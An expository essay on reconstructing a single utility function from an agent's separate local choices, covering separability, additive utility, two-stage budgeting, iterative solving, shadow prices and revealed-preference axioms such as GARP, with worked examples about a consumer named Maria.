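# Reconstructing a Global Utility Function from Separate Local Optimisation Problems

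## What a local problem is and what its solution reveals

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every option an agent could choose, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. In textbook theory, each agent has a single utility function that covers everything the agent cares about. But people mostly make decisions separately, choosing a diet, then a savings plan, then a working week, each with its own options and its own measure of success. Reconstructing a global utility function means working backwards from these separate choices to one function that would have produced all of them. Sometimes only one function does, up to harmless changes of scale, but more often a great many do, and sometimes none does.

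Suppose Maria decides to spend 120 euros on food, save 80 euros and work 35 hours in an ordinary week. She chose each amount separately, treating the other two as given. What single objective, if any, would account for all three choices?

Each of Maria's options is a triple (f, s, h) of euros spent on food, euros saved and hours worked; the rest of her income goes on everything else. A *local problem* is a set of feasible options within a larger space, together with the function or ranking that the agent maximises over that set. In Maria's food problem, f can range from 0 to 200 while s stays at 80 and h at 35, and her measure of success might be u(f) = −(f − 120)². The *local solution* is the option she chooses, f = 120, where u has its maximum, 0.

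A *global utility function* is one function U on the whole space of triples whose maximisation would yield every local solution. One candidate is

U(f, s, h) = −(f − 120)² − (s − 80)² − (h − 35)².

The *restriction* of U to a smaller set is U considered only on that set. With savings held at 80 and hours at 35, U reduces to −(f − 120)², which is Maria's food function. With hours held at 30 instead, U reduces to −(f − 120)² − 25, which is 25 lower everywhere but peaks at the same place. In *Towards a Categorical Treatment of Economics*, the economist Fernando Tohmé requires every local function to equal the restriction of U to its own domain, not just to peak at the same place.

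*Ordinal* utility carries only a ranking. If Maria prefers saving 80 euros to saving 40, and 40 to nothing, then the numbers 3, 2, 1 and the numbers 100, 7, −4 represent her ranking equally well. *Cardinal* utility also makes ratios of differences meaningful, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to get from an ordinal to a cardinal scale, using a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff that makes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good to the traveller as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, and the traveller values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff can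 then have utilities 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

The difference matters if we want to build U by adding local utilities. Suppose one weekly plan scores 2 for food and 4 for savings, and a second plan scores 0 and 5. The first plan has the higher total, 6 to 5. But if the savings scores are only ordinal, we can relabel the 5 as a 10 without changing the ranking of savings levels, and then the second plan has the higher total, 10 to 6.

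### How little the chosen point says

Suppose an observer sees nothing except Maria's three numbers. U accounts for them. So does a function W that counts a miss on savings ten times as heavily:

W(f, s, h) = −(f − 120)² − 10(s − 80)² − (h − 35)².

U and W peak at the same triple, but they rank Maria's options differently once she has to give something up. Suppose she must cut either food to 100 or savings to 70. Under U, the food cut lowers utility by 400 and the savings cut lowers it by 100, so she cuts savings. Under W, the savings cut lowers utility by 1,000, so she cuts food.

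A function V that adds the term (f − 120)(s − 80) to U is even harder to detect. The extra term is zero whenever food or savings is at its usual level, so it makes no difference in any of the three local problems. But V makes food and savings depend on each other. If a rent rise forces Maria's savings down to 60 euros, her best food budget is 110 euros under V, compared with 120 under U.

Any choice maximises some utility function. For any point a in the space of options, the function −‖x − a‖², minus the squared distance from x to a, has its only maximum at a. The choices of someone who works 80 hours, saves nothing and eats only toast therefore maximise a well-behaved utility function. Tohmé (2025), in *Local and Global Optima*, accepts that infinitely many functions fit a given set of local solutions and keeps the simplest, which for a single interior maximum is a quadratic. This is a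 reasonable way to choose a working hypothesis, but it is not evidence that anyone's preferences are quadratic.

Maria's choice to save 80 euros also doesn't show whether 80 is her ideal or whether her bank caps the account at 80 and she would gladly save more. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know which options she turned down.

### What the data allow

So the prospects of reconstruction depend on what someone knows about each local solution and on what they want to learn from it. The table sets five kinds of data against four goals. A *marginal trade-off* is the rate at which Maria would exchange a little of one thing for a little of another and be no better or worse off, say 15 euros of savings for one free hour. (At the very peak of a function like U there is no such rate to observe, because she wants no more of anything. Trade-offs appear when a budget stops her short of the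 peak.)

| Known about each local solution | Global optimum only | Ranking of the observed options | Ranking of all options | Cardinal utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen point only | Yes, if the problems do not interact | No | No | No |
| The point and the options it beat | Yes, if the problems do not interact | In part: the winner against each loser | Only in the limit, from ever more choices | Only with lotteries or similar structure among the options |
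| The full local ranking | Yes, if the problems do not interact | Yes, within each problem | Only if something links the problems | Only with lotteries or similar structure among the options |
| The local utility function, on a cardinal scale | Also when problems share a budget, once their scales match | Yes, within each problem | Only once the scales match and the problems do not interact | Within each problem; the weights between problems stay open |
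| The marginal trade-offs at the chosen point | A test: would a small shift between problems help? | No | Only from trade-offs at every point | No, since rescaling U leaves the trade-offs unchanged |

The global optimum is the cheapest goal because it is one point, and the shape of U everywhere else is irrelevant to it. If Maria's problems do not interact, her three answers side by side already are the optimum. (The exact condition is separability, which the next section takes up.)

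Ranking all the observed options also requires comparisons among those that were not chosen. Suppose Maria can save 0, 40, 80, 120 or 160 euros, and picks 80. Economists infer that she ranks 80 at least as high as each of the other four, an inference they call *revealed preference*. Five options form ten pairs, and her choice ranks only four of them. An observer could rank the rest by removing 80 and asking her to choose again, then removing each new choice in turn. Four choices, including the first, would put all five options in order, provided her preferences stay the same throughout.

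Even then, a choice does not distinguish preference from indifference. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage considered testing for indifference by adding a tiny bonus to the option the person passed over and seeing whether the choice flips. He was not satisfied with the test, because whoever runs it must already know what the person would count as a bonus (Savage, 1972).

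To rank *all* options, an observer has to assume some regularity, for instance that nearly identical options get nearly identical treatment. The space of triples is infinite and any record of choices is finite, so an unrestricted ranking could place the unobserved options anywhere. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions of this sort, enough choices between pairs bring the observer as close as desired to the true ranking. The observer may use any ranking in the permitted class that *rationalises* the data, meaning that it ranks each observed choice best among the options available. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) also treats this as a large-sample problem, with a broad condition on the class of preferences the observer allows.

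*Preference Identification* warns that utility estimates fitted to ever more data need not converge to the true utility function, even when the rankings they represent converge to the true ranking. For example, if U is the true function, then U, U/2, U/3 and so on all rank the options identically, so any choice consistent with U is consistent with all of them. Yet the sequence converges to zero, a constant function that ranks all options equally.

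Fixing the zero and the unit in advance rules that out. However, *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that when the data are finite, uniqueness up to zero and unit is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a utility function, though decision theorists have often argued as if it were sufficient. The paper studies choices among monetary payments that depend on how the world turns out, and assumes that an agent prefers a payment that is larger in every case. Under that assumption, an observer who can recover the agent's ranking from the data can also recover the utility function, for most of the standard models of choice under uncertainty. Maria's case is harder than an investor's because there is no similar agreement about whether more hours or more meals are better.

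### Why people and models solve local problems

U has to be reconstructed because economists mostly do not work with it from the start. Partial equilibrium analysis, a standard method of applied economics, isolates the decision problem at hand and assumes that other things remain equal (Hayashi 2017, *Introduction*). The reason is largely practical, since a model in which many markets clear at once is hard to analyse by hand (Hayashi 2021, *Partial Equilibrium Analysis*). Similarly, Tohmé (2023), in *Dynamic Arrangements in Economic Theory*, argues that anyone who tried to write down and solve a single agent's whole problem would probably find it intractable and might learn little more by doing so. The modeller therefore picks a function u suited to the question and maximises that. Tohmé notes that this assumes preferences within the problem are independent of preferences over everything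 outside it.

*Partial Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, gives the usual conditions for that assumption to be safe. The good should have no close substitutes or complements, and it should take up only a small part of the consumer's budget. Buying it then leaves the consumer with almost as much to spend on other things (income effects are negligible), and the modeller can treat all other goods as one composite commodity. Salt meets these conditions, but Maria's problems fall far short of them because her hours determine her income and food and savings each take a large share of it.

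The test also implies that if a good is small enough to have no income effects at all, the consumer does not care about it, so it makes no sense to ask what the consumer would pay for it. Hayashi (2013), in *Smallness of a commodity and partial equilibrium analysis*, calls this a conceptual dilemma and answers it with a limiting argument over a continuum of commodities, in which each good shrinks but willingness to pay for it does not disappear. This argument strengthens the case for the one-good model, but it does not help with large items like working hours.

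Agents have their own reason to think locally. Savage began with an idealised person who makes only one decision in life, how to live, and settles every contingency in advance. He thought it "utterly ridiculous" to attempt this in practice, and added that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. People instead isolate situations simple enough to think through completely, which he called small worlds. He could give no general rule for choosing them.

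His example of a small world is a man named Jones, who can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible at the same price, or keep the money. The local problem treats these options as three certain outcomes, but each is a gamble when the rest of Jones's life is considered. The convertible is worth its fragility only if Jones gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for. An illness in the family would make either car a mistake, and high inflation would make either one a good buy. Jones's local utility for the convertible therefore already includes his guesses about holidays, illness and prices, and an observer who copied it into a global function as a plain taste for convertibles would misread him.

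Savage also asked when a small world agrees with the large one. If a small world satisfies his axioms, its utilities automatically match those of the large world, which he found somewhat surprising. Its probabilities might not match, and although he could state the condition under which they do, he found no satisfactory way to check it without taking the imaginary lifetime decision more seriously than he wished to.

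### The agent's task and the observer's

Maria and an economist who studies her might both want to know her U. They would use much of the same mathematics, but Maria can do things that the economist cannot.

An agent can set herself new problems whenever she likes. Tohmé describes an agent who does not know U, solves problems one by one, guesses at a function that fits the answers, and corrects the guess when the next problem contradicts it. An agent can also change her answers. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that when Maurice Allais gave Savage a set of choices between gambles, Savage's answers broke his own axioms, and he then revised the answers until they fitted. On this view, an agent starts with snap judgements, then repeatedly checks them against each other and adjusts them. This process produces consistent utilities and probabilities.

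Binmore has two reservations about this. First, consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Maria could make perfectly consistent choices based on a mistaken idea of what her pension will pay. Second, the procedure requires her to examine every contingency beforehand, which is possible only in a small world. She might manage this for a week of meals and working hours, but probably not for a career.

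The economist has a finite record of choices and must accept it as it is, including any mistakes. Chambers and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that the agent sometimes picks the worse of two options but is always more likely to pick the better one. A contradiction in the record may then be noise, or it may mean that no single U exists. For Maria, the same contradiction is a reason to reconsider one of her choices.

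The two tasks also tend to go with different ideas of what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are dispositions to choose, an agent can compare any two options, because she will end up with one of them when faced with both. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and Maria may never have judged whether an extra free hour is worth 15 euros of savings. If she hasn't, that part of her U does not exist yet, and more data on her past choices will not supply it.

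## When separate optima add up to the global optimum

Whether separate solutions deliver the best overall plan depends on how the problems interact, and two variables are enough to show this. Let an agent choose numbers x and y, with

U(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² − c(x − 1)(y − 1),

where c is a constant between −2 and 2. For any such c, U has one peak, at (1, 1), where it equals 0. The first two terms penalise x and y for missing their targets. The third makes the cost of missing one target depend on how far off the other variable is.

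Now let the agent solve two local problems, choosing x while y stays at 0 and choosing y while x stays at 0. For a fixed y, the best x is the one at which the slope −2(x − 1) − c(y − 1) is zero, which gives

x = 1 − c(y − 1)/2.

With y = 0 this is 1 + c/2, and by symmetry the other problem has the same answer.

If c = 1, both local solutions are 1.5. Each is a sensible answer to its own problem, because overshooting on one variable partly makes up for a shortfall on the other. But when both variables overshoot, there is no shortfall to make up for, and U is −0.75 at (1.5, 1.5) when the agent could have had 0. Changing x alone and leaving y at 0 also gives −0.75, so applying the second local solution adds nothing. If c = 1.5, applying the second solution after the first lowers U from about −0.44 to about −1.97.

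These isolated solutions are correct only when c = 0. Solving for x with y held at 1 also gives the right answer, x = 1, for every c. Maria was in this position, which is why her choices didn't reveal whether food and savings interacted. An agent can't generally count on this, because knowing the best y in advance means having already solved half of the whole problem.

### Separable groups

With c = 0, the agent ranks the values of x in the same order whatever y is. Economists call a group of variables with this property *separable*. Leontief and Sono conceived the idea independently in the 1940s, and Blackorby, Primont and Russell (1975), in *Budgeting, Decentralization, and Aggregation*, trace what later economists made of it. Preferences are *weakly separable*, for a given division of the variables into groups, if every group is separable from the rest. Barten and Böhm (1982), in *Consumer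 Theory*, show that for continuous preferences this amounts to being able to write

U = V(v₁(x₁), …, vₖ(xₖ)),

where x₁ now stands for all the variables in group 1, v₁ scores that group on its own, and V rises whenever any of the scores rises.

Weak separability is enough for local optima to combine, provided that the agent can pair any option in one group with any option in another. Take an arbitrary plan (x, y), and let x* and y* be the local solutions. Replacing x with x* can't make the plan worse, since x* is at least as good as x alongside every y. Replacing y with y* can't make it worse either. So (x*, y*) is at least as good as the plan we started from, whatever that was. (Strictly, the optimum requires less than this. The best x has to be the same for every y, but the rest of the ranking could vary. The rest of the ranking matters as soon as the best x sells out.)

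Preferences that fail the condition are easy to find. Bergstrom, in *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences*, describes a commuter who would rather drive to work than cycle. She prefers a car to a bicycle if she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle if she has none. Her ranking of vehicles depends on the amount of petrol, so she can't choose a vehicle first and think about petrol afterwards.

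When U is smooth, there is a test that uses marginal trade-offs. Pick two goods i and j inside the group and a good k outside it. The group is separable from k if the trade-off between i and j stays the same as k changes:

∂/∂xₖ [ (∂U/∂xᵢ) / (∂U/∂xⱼ) ] = 0, for every i and j in the group.

One pair of goods can pass the test while the other fails. With U = x₁x₂x₃ + x₄, the trade-off between goods 1 and 2 is x₂ to x₁, which doesn't involve goods 3 and 4. But the trade-off between goods 3 and 4 is x₁x₂ to 1, which depends on the amounts of goods 1 and 2. An agent with this U could choose the proportions of goods 1 and 2 in isolation, but not those of goods 3 and 4.

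An economist who sees only purchases and prices needs a different test. Uzawa and Goldman (1964), in *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, derived conditions on how purchases respond to prices, and *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) states the condition for weak separability in a form that suits data. Suppose bus fares rise and the consumer receives just enough extra income to be no worse off. If food is separable, the fare can affect her purchases of bread and cheese only by changing her total spending on food, so those purchases must change in the same ratio as when her income changes. If a raise increases her cheese purchases by twice as much as her bread purchases, the compensated fare rise must also change her cheese purchases by twice as much, and any other ratio is evidence against separability.

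The swapping argument also requires outcomes to be certain. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 2013) gives an example in which utility is the product of two scores. Plan A yields scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Plan B yields each of those with probability 1/4 and (1/3, 1/3) with probability 1/2. Plan A has the higher expected score on both attributes, 1/2 against 5/12, but Plan B is better because its expected product is 1/18, while A's product is always zero. Ha and Haddawy prove that a plan with the higher expected score on every attribute is better overall if utility is a sum of the scores. If the formula includes products, they also have to assume that the attributes are statistically independent under each plan.

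### Additive utility

Weak separability does not determine how the groups' scores combine. Take U = v₁ + v₂v₃, with all three scores positive, where v₁ might score food, v₂ free time and v₃ the money to enjoy it with. Raising any one score raises U, so the three local optima together still form a global optimum. But the amount of food the agent would give up for more free time depends on the money, so food and free time together are not a separable group.

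Preferences are *additively separable* if the agent's ranking has a representation of the form U = v₁ + … + vₖ. This requires every union of groups to be separable, not just every group. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that this condition is also sufficient if preferences are continuous and at least three groups matter to the agent. Bergstrom adds that the functions vᵢ are then unique except for a common unit and a separate zero for each. Additivity therefore gives the agent a cardinal scale without lotteries.

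Two groups are a harder case, because there are no smaller unions to check. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) notes that one then has to assume a further condition separately, which with three groups would follow from separability. Bergstrom uses a version called double cancellation and shows a function that violates it, U = a + b + ab². Here (a, b) = (1, 1) and (3, 0) are both worth 3, while (3, 2) and (8, 1) are both worth 17. If an additive utility represented the same ranking, we would have

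v₁(1) + v₂(1) = v₁(3) + v₂(0) and v₁(3) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(1).

Adding these and cancelling common terms gives v₁(1) + v₂(2) = v₁(8) + v₂(0), so the agent should be indifferent between (1, 2) and (8, 0). But U(1, 2) = 7 and U(8, 0) = 8.

A formula's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it can be turned into a sum. The formula 1 + a + b + ab also appears to have an interaction, but it equals (1 + a)(1 + b), so taking logarithms turns it into a sum without changing the ranking. A quicker test than searching for violations is to check whether the logarithm of the ratio of the two partial derivatives is the sum of a function of a and a function of b.

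Debreu's theorem also relies on goods that come in continuous amounts. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026) describes what can go wrong without them. With up to four yes-or-no items, separability of every subset guarantees an additive utility, but with five it doesn't. Suppose someone choosing among items a to e prefers {b, c, e} to {a, d}, {a, e} to {b, c}, {c, d} to {b, e}, and {b} to {c, e}. A full ranking can include these four preferences and still have every subset separable. Yet if each item had a fixed value, adding the four inequalities would put a + 2b + 2c + d + 2e on both sides, and the total would have to be greater than itself.

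### Two groups that share a good

Local problems often share a variable. Maria might weigh food against savings on one occasion, and savings against working hours on another. In 1968 the economist W. M. Gorman proved that if both pairs are separable, the consequence is much stronger than two scores that both depend on savings.

Keeney (1976) restates the theorem in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. Suppose two separable groups share at least one variable and neither contains the other. Then their union, their shared part, each of the two leftover parts, and the two leftover parts combined are also separable. For the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, this makes {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 3} separable. The trade-off between goods 1 and 3 therefore does not depend on good 2, even though this was not assumed. Every subset of the three goods is separable, so by Debreu's theorem utility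 can be written as the sum u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃).

There is a short proof for three goods when U is smooth and more of each good is always better. Since {1, 2} is separable, U = F(f(x₁, x₂), x₃) for some F and f. Let r(f, x₃) be the rate at which F trades f against good 3, and write f₁ and f₂ for the partial derivatives of f, and f₁₂ for its cross-derivative. The trade-off between goods 2 and 3 is then r·f₂. Since {2, 3} is separable from good 1, this can't change with x₁. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

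∂(ln r)/∂f = −f₁₂ / (f₁f₂).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x₃, so the left-hand side can't depend on x₃ either. Therefore ln r = p(f) + q(x₃) for some functions p and q, and U ranks options in the same way as φ(f) + ψ(x₃), where φ′ = eᵖ and ψ′ = e^(−q). This separates good 3 from the other two. The displayed equation now reads f₁₂ = −p′(f)f₁f₂, and substituting this into the cross-derivative of φ(f(x₁, x₂)) gives zero, so φ(f(x₁, x₂)) is the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂.

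If there are goods outside the two groups, the three-good sum is one input to a larger function, and the theorem does not restrict the other goods. Longer chains work the same way, so the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4} together make all four goods additive. Keeney proves a corresponding result for preferences between gambles, in which the scores either add or multiply.

The additive result requires continuous preferences and goods that vary over connected ranges in all combinations, because the additive form can fail on irregular domains. Separability must also be strict. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) constructs examples in which Gorman's result fails when it is not. Suppose a recipe uses three ingredients in equal amounts, so that utility is min(x₁, x₂, x₃). More of the third ingredient never reverses the cook's ranking of amounts of the first two, but it can turn a tie into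 a strict preference. With one egg, the cook is indifferent between one unit each of flour and sugar and five units each, but with ten eggs the cook prefers five. No sum can represent these preferences. Extra units of one ingredient alone are useless, so the sum would have to give each ingredient the same value at 1 as at 2, and (1, 1, 1) would then tie with (2, 2, 2), which the cook prefers.

The assumption that two groups with a good in common are both separable is therefore a strong one. For Maria, it would mean that no two of food, savings and hours interact. If she values takeaways more in a long working week, her trade-off between food and savings depends on her hours, so the first of the two assumptions is false.

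Groups can also share a good under less demanding conditions. *Latent Separability* (Blundell and Robin, 2000) lets a good enter more than one group and identifies the groups by the goods that belong to only one of them. *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) requires only that goods 1 and 3 be independent once good 2 is fixed, along with a condition that makes the scales comparable across amounts of good 2. Utility then takes the form f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃). This is weaker than full additivity, but one can still find the optimum by solving for goods 1 and 3 separately at each level of good 2 and then choosing the best level.

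### Budgeting in two stages

So far the agent could combine any x with any y. A budget breaks this assumption even when tastes are separable, because money spent on food can't be spent on clothes. In 1957 the economist Robert Strotz described a consumer who budgets in two stages. She first divides her income among branches such as food and clothing, then spends each branch's allotment without considering the others.

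The second stage works exactly when preferences are weakly separable. Barten and Böhm prove sufficiency with another swap. The food branch receives the amount that the overall optimum spends on food. If the consumer could find a better food basket for that money, she could swap it into the overall plan and improve the plan at no extra cost, so the plan would not have been optimal. She needs only food prices and the food budget to choose her food.

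Setting the food budget is harder, since in general it depends on every price. Suppose a consumer has 40 euros to spend on hats, gloves, bread and cheese, and her utility function is 2√x₁ + 2√x₂ + √(x₃x₄), which comes from an exercise by Bergstrom. When each good costs 1 euro, she splits any clothing budget z evenly and gets 2√(2z) from it, and she splits the remaining 40 − z evenly between bread and cheese and gets (40 − z)/2. The total is highest at z = 8. If the price of bread rises to 4 euros, each euro spent on food yields half as much utility as before, and the best clothing budget rises from 8 to 32 euros, although the price of clothes hasn't changed. She still splits it evenly between hats and gloves. If she kept to her old budgets, her utility would be 16 instead of 18.

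In this example, the consumer can set the budgets for food and clothes using two price indices instead of all four prices. The food index is the square root of the product of the two food prices, and the clothes index is similar. Gorman (1959), in *Separable Utility and Aggregation*, worked out when such indices exist. As Blackorby and colleagues report his result, weakly separable preferences allow them in two cases. In one, the consumer keeps the same proportions within each branch whatever its budget, as here. In the other, the branches are additive and each belongs to a special class, which includes every branch where purchases of each good rise linearly with the budget. Barten and Böhm call these conditions restrictive. When they don't hold, the consumer can still find the budgets by solving the whole problem at once, but then the first stage saves her no work.

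Separability therefore justifies having a budget for each group, but not keeping that budget fixed when prices change. *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting* (2026) makes this point about households that keep money for different purposes in separate accounts. *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting* (2026) shows that an observer may find a household's purchases consistent within every account even though the allotments fit no overall plan, and that rational two-stage budgeting places additional restrictions on the data.

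### Solving in turn

When tastes do interact, the simplest repair is to solve each problem again using the latest solution to the other. In the quadratic example with c = 1, the agent solves for x with y at 0, then for y using the new x, then for x again using the new y. The error in each new solution is −1/2 times the error in the other variable. Starting from y = 0, an error of −1, the successive errors are 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125, and U rises from −3 to −0.75, then about −0.19, then about −0.05. For other values of c, each step multiplies the error by −c/2, so the process converges whenever c is between −2 and 2, though slowly near the ends of that range.

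The agent sometimes has to optimise the variables one at a time to reach the global optimum. With a third variable, the same interaction between every pair and c = 1.5, U still has its single peak at 1 for every variable, and solving for each variable in turn still reaches it. But if the agent updates all three at once, each in response to the old values of the other two, the error in each variable grows in size, from −1 to 1.5, then −2.25, then 3.375. This happens because each update compensates for errors that the other two updates are already correcting.

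Solving the local problems in turn can also get stuck. Let U = 3·min(x, y) − x − y, with x and y between 0 and 1, as with left and right shoes that cost 1 each, where a pair is worth 3. At (0, 0), buying either shoe alone costs money and produces no pair, so staying put solves both local problems. The best plan is (1, 1), where U = 1. The agent gets stuck in the same way at every point with x = y short of (1, 1). This happens even though U is concave and so has no separate peaks. The cause is the kink along the line x = y, where changing either variable alone lowers U but increasing both together raises it.

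Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, study the same difficulty in teams of AI agents, where each agent improves one part of a shared solution while the other parts stay unchanged. Their convergence proof assumes that single-part changes can always close some fixed fraction of the gap to the optimum. With finitely many options, this assumption holds if and only if every solution that no single-part change can improve is optimal. Their example of how it can fail is two software modules whose shared interface can change only if both modules change together. The agents take turns, and each also adds to its own objective a correction for how its changes affect the other parts. In a robot-routing task, a team of three agents with these corrections found collision-free plans in every run, while the same team without them rarely did.

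The agent can escape the trap by solving for x at every possible y, not only the current one. For any y, the best number of left shoes is x = y. Substituting this into U leaves 3y − 2y = y, so the best y is 1. In *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities*, Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex (2011) build general algorithms on this step, which they call eliminating a variable. The method is exact, but the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of variables that interact, because the agent needs the best x for each combination of values of the variables that x interacts with.

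### A common price

Solving for one variable at a time doesn't help when the variables interact through a shared budget. Let U = 2 ln x + ln y, with 90 euros to divide between x and y. Suppose the agent starts with 45 euros on each. While y stays at 45, the most she can spend on x is 45, and the same limit applies to y while x stays at 45. She therefore never changes the plan, even though it isn't optimal. The last euro spent on x adds about 2/45 to her utility and the last euro spent on y adds about 1/45, so she should move money from y to x.

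The two problems lack a common value for a euro. Replacing each fixed budget with the same charge of λ units of utility per euro supplies one. The agent then maximises 2 ln x − λx in one problem and ln y − λy in the other, and gets x = 2/λ and y = 1/λ. If λ = 1/20, she spends only 40 + 20 = 60 euros, so the charge is too high. If λ = 1/40, she spends 80 + 40 = 120, so it is too low. At λ = 1/30 she spends exactly 90, with 60 on x and 30 on y, and the last euro adds 1/30 of a unit of utility in each problem. With the right division, about 85 euros would have made her as well off as the even split of 90 did, so her fixed budgets wasted about 5 euros.

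The two problems need to share only λ. *Integrability and Generalized Separability* makes the corresponding point that, when utility is additive across goods, demand for any one good depends on the other prices only through a single number like λ. In *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, one shadow price likewise governs the allotments to all the branches in the additive case of two-stage budgeting.

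Like any sum of utilities, a common price requires local utilities on matching scales. For example, replacing 2 ln x with 4 ln x doesn't change the ranking of x-values, but it moves the best division from 60 and 30 to 72 and 18.

For the separate optima to add up to the global optimum, returns must also diminish. Suppose U = x² + y², and the agent again has 90 euros but can spend at most 60 on each item. The best plan is to spend 60 on one and 30 on the other. But at any price per euro, the agent does best in each separate problem by spending either nothing or the full 60, because each further euro is worth more than the one before. Total spending can then be 0, 60 or 120 euros, but no price makes it 90.

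## Testing a set of choices and building a utility function from them

Maria's three local solutions could not contradict each other because she chose the same combination of food, savings and hours in all three problems. When an agent chooses different options from different sets, the choices can contradict each other, so an observer has to check for contradictions before building a utility function.

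Suppose Maria has three possible weekly plans, a, b and c, but only two are ever available at a time. She picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Any two of these choices are consistent with some ranking, but that ranking contradicts the third. For instance, choosing a over b and b over c fits the ranking a, b, c, which puts a above c, but she picked c over a. An observer could therefore check every pair of local problems, find no conflict, and still have no ranking that fits all three.

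Strictly speaking, one ranking does fit, with all three plans tied. A utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises any set of choices. The test can therefore reject a set of choices only if the observer has some reason to think that a chosen option was strictly better than one the agent passed over.

### Choices from menus

Richter (1966), in *Revealed Preference Theory*, gave a test for choices from any collection of menus. It assumes that the observer knows every option the agent would accept from each menu, so that an option she would not accept must be worse than one she would. Write x R y if she accepts x from some menu that also contains y, and x P y if she also rejects y there. Richter's *congruence axiom* says that there is no chain

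x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K with x_K P x₁.

In *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state his theorem that the choices satisfy this axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive ranking whose best options in each menu are exactly those the agent accepts. Maria's choices violate the axiom because a R b, b R c and c P a.

The axiom is necessary because a ranking that fitted a forbidden chain would put x₁ at least as high as x_K and also strictly below it. To show that it is sufficient, we join the R-links into chains and count x as at least as good as y whenever a chain leads from x to y. This ranking is transitive but may leave some pairs uncompared. By Szpilrajn's theorem, we can always fill in the missing comparisons without reversing any strict ones. If the agent accepted x and rejected y from the same menu, congruence guarantees that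 no chain leads back from y to x, so x stays strictly above y.

With finitely many options, we can turn the ranking into a utility function by numbering the options from the bottom up. With infinitely many, a utility function may not exist. For example, someone who always prefers more savings, and uses free time only to break ties, can rank every combination of the two, but no utility function represents that ranking.

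Maria's cycle also depends on a gap in the data, because nobody has seen her choose from all three plans at once. If she accepted a from {a, b, c}, that would conflict directly with her choice from {a, c}, where she took c and rejected a. Accepting b or c would conflict with one of her other choices in the same way. If the observer sees choices from every finite menu, any irrationality shows up as a conflict between the choices from two menus. Lahiri (1998), in *Chernoff and a new Congruence Axiom Implies Full Rationality*, describes this as well known. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) contrast theorists such as Arrow and Sen, who assumed that all finite menus were available, with those such as Richter and Hansson, who allowed any collection of menus. The local problems a person faces in life include only a small fraction of the possible menus, so the observer has to look for long chains.

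### Choices from budgets

An observer usually sees only what a shopper bought and what everything cost, not what else she would have accepted. To get strict comparisons from this data, economists assume *local non-satiation*, which means that close to any bundle of goods there is another one that the shopper likes better. This is true of anyone who always wants a bit more of something.

Let x_t be the bundle she buys on trip t, when prices are p_t, and let p_t·z be the cost of a bundle z at those prices. Write x_t R z if z costs no more than x_t at prices p_t, and x_t P z if z costs strictly less. If x_t R z, she could have bought z, so x_t is at least as good as z. If x_t P z, she could also have bought any bundle close enough to z, including one better than z, so x_t is strictly better than z.

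The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids any chain x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K with x_K P x₁. It has the same form as Richter's axiom, but it uses costs instead of rejections.

Two older axioms rule out ties. Under the *weak axiom* (WARP), which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, x_t R x_s and x_s R x_t cannot both hold if the two bundles differ. The *strong axiom* (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker proposed in 1950, forbids any cycle of R-links among bundles that are not all the same. Suppose rice and beans cost 1 euro a kilo each, and Maria spends 4 euros on 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans one week, and on 1 kilo of rice and 3 of beans the next. Her choices violate both WARP and SARP but satisfy GARP, which allows her to be indifferent between the two bundles. Dziewulski and colleagues report that SARP is the right axiom if the utility function must have only one best bundle in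 every budget.

Data can also satisfy WARP and violate GARP. Suppose Maria buys one kilo of food on each of three trips:

- When rice, pasta and potatoes cost 2, 1 and 3 euros a kilo, she buys rice.
- When they cost 3, 2 and 1 euros, she buys pasta.
- When they cost 1, 3 and 2 euros, she buys potatoes.

She spends 2 euros each time. When she buys rice, a kilo of pasta costs less than that. When she buys pasta, a kilo of potatoes does, and when she buys potatoes, a kilo of rice does. Her choices form the same cycle as plans a, b and c, with no direct reversal because the remaining food always costs 3 euros. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) notes that, in general, SARP implies both WARP and GARP, but neither of those implies the other.

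This example needs three goods. With only two, a well-behaved utility function exists whenever no two trips conflict. (Here and in the next paragraph, a conflict between two trips means that x_t R x_s and x_s P x_t. Many recent papers use the name WARP for the absence of such conflicts, which allows ties.)

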